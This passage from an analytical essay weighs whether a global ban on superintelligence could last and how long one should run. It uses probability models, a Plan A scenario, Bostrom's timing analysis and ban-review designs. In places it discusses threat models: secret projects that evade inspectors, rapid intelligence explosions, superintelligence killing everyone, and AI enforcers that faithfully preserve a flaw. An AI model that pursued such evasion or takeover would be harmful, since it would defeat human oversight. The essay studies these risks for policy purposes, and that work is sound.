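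A functioning ban would be some evidence that a ban can lead to lasting safety. If the major powers had given up superintelligence for a century and paid for the inspections, they would have shown that they can make a large shared sacrifice for safety. They would also have inspectors, channels for resolving disputes and habits of cooperation that might help with engineered pandemics.

Thorstad (2023) also argues, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that people often confuse the risk in one period with cumulative risk. One of his examples is Bostrom's claim about a future in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. Bostrom values a reduction of one hundred-millionth in the probability of catastrophe at a hundred million lives or more. This reduction is in the cumulative risk, so it is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one in a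 hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk per century, if constant, would have to be below about two in a million.

A supporter of a ban can easily make the same mistake by presenting a 1% chance of humanity lasting a million years as a modest claim. If the risk is constant, it must be below 0.05% per century for humanity to have that chance, which is about 1/360 of Ord's estimate for the next hundred years. Thorstad adds that people today can do something about the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably very little about the risk a million years from now.

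The supporter can reply that the risk need not be constant or known. If there is a 2% chance that humanity becomes almost perfectly safe within a few centuries, and an even chance of surviving until then, multiplying the two gives the 1%. Cheap sensors and sterilization might make engineered pandemics containable, for instance, and local food production might let people survive a nuclear winter. Nobody has shown that such defenses would work, or that later inventions wouldn't defeat them. But to be certain that catastrophe will come, we would have to rule out every such outcome, and Thorstad's arguments show only that those who predict lasting safety have given weak reasons for expecting it.

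Many people think the strongest reason to expect the time of perils to end is that a superintelligence that shared human goals might manage the other risks. Thorstad also sets this possibility aside, as too large a subject for his paper. A permanent ban would rule it out, so the ban's supporters have more need of another way to end the time of perils.

### What could hold a ban in place

If the world can't reach lasting safety soon, the ban would have to become extremely stable. Bostrom makes one suggestion as part of his vulnerable world hypothesis, in which he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen.

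According to the hypothesis, if people keep drawing balls, they will almost certainly devastate civilization at some point unless they greatly strengthen both the ability of governments to stop individuals and small groups before they act and the ability of the world as a whole to solve problems that no state can solve alone. A ban on superintelligence needs the same two abilities. Governments that had both could also use them against other black balls, which would reduce s as well as h in the earlier formula.

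Such a government would also remove rival states, which are the most dangerous violators. But the ban would then depend entirely on that government. If it had a 0.5% yearly chance of collapsing or being taken over by people who wanted the technology, the ban would have a half-life of only 139 years. That would be much better than twenty independent states with a combined yearly risk of 2%, but far from permanent. Premodern states' risk of ending rose over their first two centuries, which is also discouraging. And a world government strong enough to watch everyone would face the police-state objection.

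A ban backed by a moral norm might need less force. Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history, and today no government openly defends it. If people came to feel the same way about building superintelligence, few would want to try. However, millions of people still live in forced labor despite the norm. Those violations don't bring legal slavery back, but a single successful violation of a superintelligence ban might end the ban. If 10,000 groups could build superintelligence and the norm restrained 99.99% of them, one would still be willing to try.

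Norms can also weaken without anyone rejecting them. The medieval Church forbade lending at interest for centuries, while lawyers and theologians accepted one exception after another, including compensation for late payment and for profits the lender missed by making the loan. A norm against superintelligence could weaken in the same way if people kept loosening the definition of a narrow tool.

Automated enforcement is the most radical possibility. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system need not die, and its operators could store exact copies of it, compare the running system with them, and restore it if it had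 changed. If the major powers gave such an institution enough strength to defend itself, rebels and rivals would have little chance of ending it.

The risk can fall very quickly as copies are added. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, the institution acts only on a majority vote, and it repairs every copy at the end of the year. With five copies, the yearly chance that most are corrupt is about one in 100,000. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. No human inspectorate could add so much reliability with so few extra resources. But every copy shares any flaw in the original, and the system preserves that flaw just as reliably.

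It is still unclear whether real institutions could become this stable. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, if advanced AI causes explosive technological progress, many of the new ways to make institutions last will arrive in quick succession. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* is more cautious about societies that stay stable for billions of years, and calls the blog's earlier treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy".

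The larger difficulty is that a ban on general AI forbids the systems that would enforce it. Narrow tools could help find hidden clusters, but people would still have to interpret the rules, judge new cases and act against powerful violators, so the institution would drift as other human institutions do. Governments could make an exception for one general AI whose only purpose was to protect the ban, but building it would mean going through the transition the ban was supposed to avoid. Anyone who could build an AI that people could safely trust with the ban for a million years would already have solved much of the problem that made the ban necessary.

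This makes a ban more plausible as a way of preparing for the transition than as a permanent alternative to it. If researchers learned during the ban how to make an AI with reliable goals, d would fall, and a later failure of the ban would be less likely to end in disaster. If they learned nothing, the ban would have delayed the transition but added state risk.

### What a permanent ban might give up

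Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe covers extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. One example is what he calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* compares such a world to a version of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that never ends. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whom *Muddling along* also argues against, fears that the global government needed to enforce an AI ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely.

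If superintelligence could cure most diseases, help people settle other star systems and make lives far better than any today, a ban that nobody could ever lift might forfeit almost all of humanity's potential, even under a decent government. By Ord's definition, the ban could then itself be an existential catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom's scenario of a billion people on Earth for a billion years would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number alive today, and it assumes neither space travel nor digital minds. That may still be a tiny fraction of what is possible for someone who adds up the value of all possible lives, but someone who thinks a long and happy future on Earth would be a success will see much less of a loss. *AI acceleration* describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which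 even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction if people care enough about risk. An AI that made people live longer might justify more risk, because longer lives directly offset the danger of death.

The objection that an ordinary ban would deprive humanity of superintelligence forever is also in some tension with the compounding argument, which says that every ban will almost surely fail. The people running a ban can change their minds, and over thousands of years they probably will. Both criticisms can hold only if some other catastrophe strikes while people are waiting, or if the ban's supporters find a way to lock it in.

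A lock-in would make it impossible to correct a mistake. If later generations discovered a safe way to build superintelligence, or found that they needed it to stop another disaster, they still couldn't build it. The designers of the ban could instead lock in only the conditions for lifting it, such as the record of success in alignment research that Scher and colleagues propose. They would then be writing conditions for a technology that nobody yet understands, and would have to make sure that a careful government could meet them but a reckless one couldn't deliberately misinterpret them.

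## Choosing how long a ban should last

The compounding risk of failure is a good reason not to rely on a ban forever, but it doesn't show that a ban is worse than no ban, since one that fails in year 60 has still delayed the technology for 60 years. Governments can also choose a ban of limited length. The right length depends mostly on what people need to do while the ban is in force, and on what happens if it fails before they finish.

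### Finishing the work before the ban fails

If the work takes a known number of years, a planner only needs the probability that the ban will last that long. With a constant 1% yearly risk of failure, a ban has a 95% chance of lasting 5 years and a 74% chance of lasting 30. A 30-year ban that fails isn't necessarily a total loss, since it may fail late. Counting both failures and successes, a 30-year ban lasts about 26 years on average.

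But nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. It is more realistic to treat the end of the work and the failure of the ban as competing events, and ask which comes first. Suppose the work finishes at a rate of c a year and the ban fails at a rate of λ. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(c + λ)t). Multiplying this by c gives the rate at which the work finishes first at time t, and adding up over all times gives

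P(work finishes first) = ∫ c × e^(−(c + λ)t) dt = c/(c + λ)

If the work finishes at a rate c of 3% a year and the ban fails at a rate λ of 1% a year, the work has a 75% chance of finishing first. The average time until either happens is 1/(c + λ) years, which here is 25. The table gives the chance of finishing first for other illustrative rates.

| Rate at which the work finishes | Ban fails at 0.1% a year | Ban fails at 1% a year | Ban fails at 3% a year |
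|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 99% | 91% | 77% |
| 3% a year | 97% | 75% | 50% |
| 1% a year | 91% | 50% | 25% |

The odds of success depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the speed of the research helps as much as halving the risk of failure. A government that spends heavily on inspectors and little on research may be neglecting the cheaper way to improve its odds.

A constant completion rate is unrealistic, because it makes success as likely in the first year as in the thirtieth, but this has little effect on the result. If the work took exactly 33 years, the average time at a 3% rate, the chance of finishing before the ban failed would be 72% instead of 75%.

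The possibility that the work is impossible matters more. If the chance of that is 20%, the 75% falls to 60%. If the ban reached its fiftieth year with the work still unfinished, a planner who started with 20% should raise that estimate to about 53%.

### What would end the ban

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the world will need some other way out. They expect that eventually researchers will find much more efficient ways to build AI, or a rogue actor will get around the ban. They also think it would be wrong to keep the ban forever, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

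They favor using biotechnology to make people much more intelligent as the way out. They think scientists today rely too much on trial and error for a problem that people may have to solve on the first try. They hope for researchers with such good judgment that they would never expect a project to finish on time unless it would.

If scientists needed 15 years to learn how to enhance embryos safely, and the enhanced children needed 25 years to become researchers and then spent 10 years working on the problem, the ban would have to last 50 years. Its chance of lasting that long is 61% if the yearly risk of failure is 1%, and 95% if the yearly risk is 0.1%. Enhancing adults would be faster, if it worked.

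Scher and colleagues would instead lift their ban when the world meets certain conditions. They suggest requiring a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could end early if the work went well.

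Each extra condition makes the wait longer. Suppose the world meets each of four conditions at an independent rate of 3% a year. Meeting all four takes 69 years on average, compared with 33 for one. If the ban has a 1% yearly risk of failure, the chance of meeting all four before it fails is 53%, compared with 75% for one. In practice, progress on one condition would probably help with others, but governments could argue for years about whether a consensus exists.

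Barnett and Scher, who also favor a halt, list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a shorter delay called Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't predict. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving under a ceiling that both governments raise together, until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. The two countries then pause and use these AIs to work on alignment until 2040.

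The pause could continue indefinitely past the date if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but might be with the help of a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments followed the plan.

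Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the planners want to finish within a decade or two, mainly because they worry that the deal would collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The planners also estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips. Waiting becomes much more dangerous after somewhat more than a decade, when they estimate that a secret project using those chips would reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves.

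At a yearly risk of 5%, a ten-year ban has about a 60% chance of lasting its full term, while a 50-year ban has only about an 8% chance. But in the illustrative model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, even a five-year pause was too long.

### Comparing a ban with no ban

Suppose, for illustration, that developing superintelligence without preparation carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that 30 years of preparation would reduce this to 10%. If a failed ban leaves the world exactly as it would have been without one, a 30-year ban with a 1% yearly risk of failure gives an overall chance of catastrophe of

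0.74 × 10% + 0.26 × 50% ≈ 20%

That is far better than 50%, even though the ban has about a one in four chance of failing. A ban with a 5% yearly risk would probably fail before year 30, but it would still reduce the chance of catastrophe to 41%.

The calculation overstates the risk from bans that fail late, because it assumes that nobody has prepared even by year 29. If preparation steadily reduces the danger from 50% to 10% over the 30 years, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 15%. On the other hand, if nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats carry a combined 0.1% yearly risk of permanent catastrophe during the wait, they add about two percentage points to the original 20%.

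All of this depends on people using the time well. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### When a failed ban is worse than none

The most important assumption in this comparison is that a failed ban does no harm, when it might do a great deal. Careful companies would obey the ban, so the first people to build superintelligence might be those who broke it. A secret project would have few outside experts to check its work, and its leaders might rush to finish before inspectors found them.

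Computing power could also build up during the ban. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how dangerous this could be under Plan A, which restrains software while companies keep building data centers. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers could also use any algorithms the deal had kept out of use.

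How much this matters depends on how dangerous development would be without a ban. The table shows the overall chance of catastrophe under a 30-year ban that has a 1% yearly risk of failure. In each row, 30 years of preparation removes four-fifths of the original danger.

| Chance of catastrophe with no ban | With the ban, if failure is no worse than no ban | If failure brings a 75% chance of catastrophe | If failure always brings catastrophe |
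|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 20% | 8% | 22% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% | 28% |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely without a ban should prefer the ban even if its failure would certainly be catastrophic. If they think it is only 10% likely, they should prefer no ban if failure would bring more than about a 33% chance of catastrophe. Forethought similarly argues that speeding up an intelligence explosion can't make things much worse if it is already 99% likely to kill everyone, but could do great harm if the danger would otherwise have been 10%.

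Plan A proposes making the buildup reversible. Each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy them, and each would destroy the other's if that country cheated. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Because the deal also covers chip factories and robots, carrying out the threat would destroy most of both economies.

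Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of hardware. But better software can leak to secret projects. The MIRI draft would also let computing power build up, although under monitoring.

### When to stop waiting

A ban should continue for as long as another year does more good than harm. Counting only the risk of catastrophe, that is true while

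r × p > λ × (q − p) + s × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if governments lifted the ban now, and r is the proportion by which another year of research would reduce it. The left side is the resulting reduction in risk. On the right, λ is the yearly risk that the ban fails, and q is the chance of catastrophe if it does, so q − p is the extra danger if the ban fails rather than ending in an orderly way. The last term accounts for s, the yearly risk from everything else, which matters only if superintelligence would have turned out well.

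If failure is no worse than lifting the ban at that moment, q equals p and λ drops out. The risk of failure is then no reason to plan a shorter ban. Each year, the researchers either gain another year or end up where they would have been if governments had lifted the ban.

Suppose lifting the ban now would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, research cuts that chance by 5% of its current level each year, and other risks add 0.1% a year. If the ban's failure is no worse than lifting it, governments should plan to wait about 64 years, whether the yearly risk of failure is 0.1% or 3%. If failure brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the best length falls to about 53 years at a 0.1% yearly risk of failure, 24 years at 1% and 10 years at 3%. Governments that can't make a ban's failure less dangerous should therefore plan a shorter ban, especially when the yearly risk of failure is high.

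In this example, the danger from superintelligence would be about 2% after 64 years, and waiting any longer would do more harm than good. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs similar risks against each other, also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

These lengths leave out everyone who dies of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts this at 170,000 people a day and considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises average life expectancy when

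(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can still make sense in this model if research reduces the danger quickly enough. But each year of waiting now carries a 2.5% chance of death for the average person, 25 times the 0.1% risk in the previous example. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

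| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger starts at 20% | Danger starts at 50% | Danger starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow research can make the best delay shorter, because people would die while waiting for little improvement. The best delay also depends heavily on how much people value distant years of life. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the danger starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

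Bostrom also thinks a pause does the most good once developers have a system they can test but haven't yet deployed widely. Under many assumptions, he would move quickly to that point and then wait for months or a few years. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before it, partly to avoid the more intrusive controls that a dangerous model would require. Their approach provides less information about the final system, but it requires much less confidence that developers can keep such a system contained.

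Bostrom arrives at short delays largely because his calculation leaves out future generations. He notes that his earlier work, which counted them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. People alive today may not accept his calculation either. It implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait. But in *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65, calls this kind of acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

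### A fixed term or regular reviews

A fixed term is probably easier to agree on, and it forces supporters to make their case again before the ban can continue. But companies could prepare for the end date by stockpiling chips and recruiting researchers, ready to start work on the first legal day. A government would also have less to fear from breaking the ban in its last year, since the other members could no longer threaten to end an agreement that was ending anyway.

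The end date might also come before the work is done. In the earlier example, where the work finishes at a rate of 3% a year and the ban fails at 1%, a 30-year ban has a 52% chance of lasting until the work is done, a 17% chance of failing first, and a 30% chance of expiring with the work unfinished. Without an end date, the work has a 75% chance of finishing before the ban fails.

Members could renew a fixed-term ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But every renewal is another chance for the ban to end. If two powers had to renew an AI ban every five years, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, this alone would add about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of failure. Under an indefinite treaty, a government that wanted to leave would have to withdraw openly, which is usually harder than letting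 an agreement lapse.

The danger of an indefinite ban is that nobody ever lifts it. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and the country closed its last remaining reactors in 2023. Bostrom suggests that leaders might keep putting off superintelligence, like a swimmer facing cold water who always decides "not today". Each new generation of healthy, comfortable leaders could also have its own reasons to wait. Competition between countries would normally limit such delays, but a successful worldwide ban would remove that pressure.

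Regular reviews help only if the people conducting them can agree to lift the ban. Suppose two powers review an AI ban every five years and both must agree to lift it. If each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing at each review once the work that justified the ban is finished, the ban lasts another 17.5 years on average. At a 1% yearly risk of failure, it has about a 15% chance of failing before it is lifted.

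When the completion date is very uncertain, an indefinite ban with regular reviews still seems better than a fixed term. Its drafters should say in advance what evidence would count as success, so that reviewers can't keep raising the standard. Reviewers should also be free to end the ban before the work is complete. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to compare the risk that a secret project succeeds with the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

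Governments could also lift the ban in stages. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's danger. Governments could similarly allow somewhat larger AI training runs, pause for testing after each increase, and stop again if a test went badly. But each increase would also bring legal AI systems closer to superintelligence, leaving less time to stop anyone who cheated.
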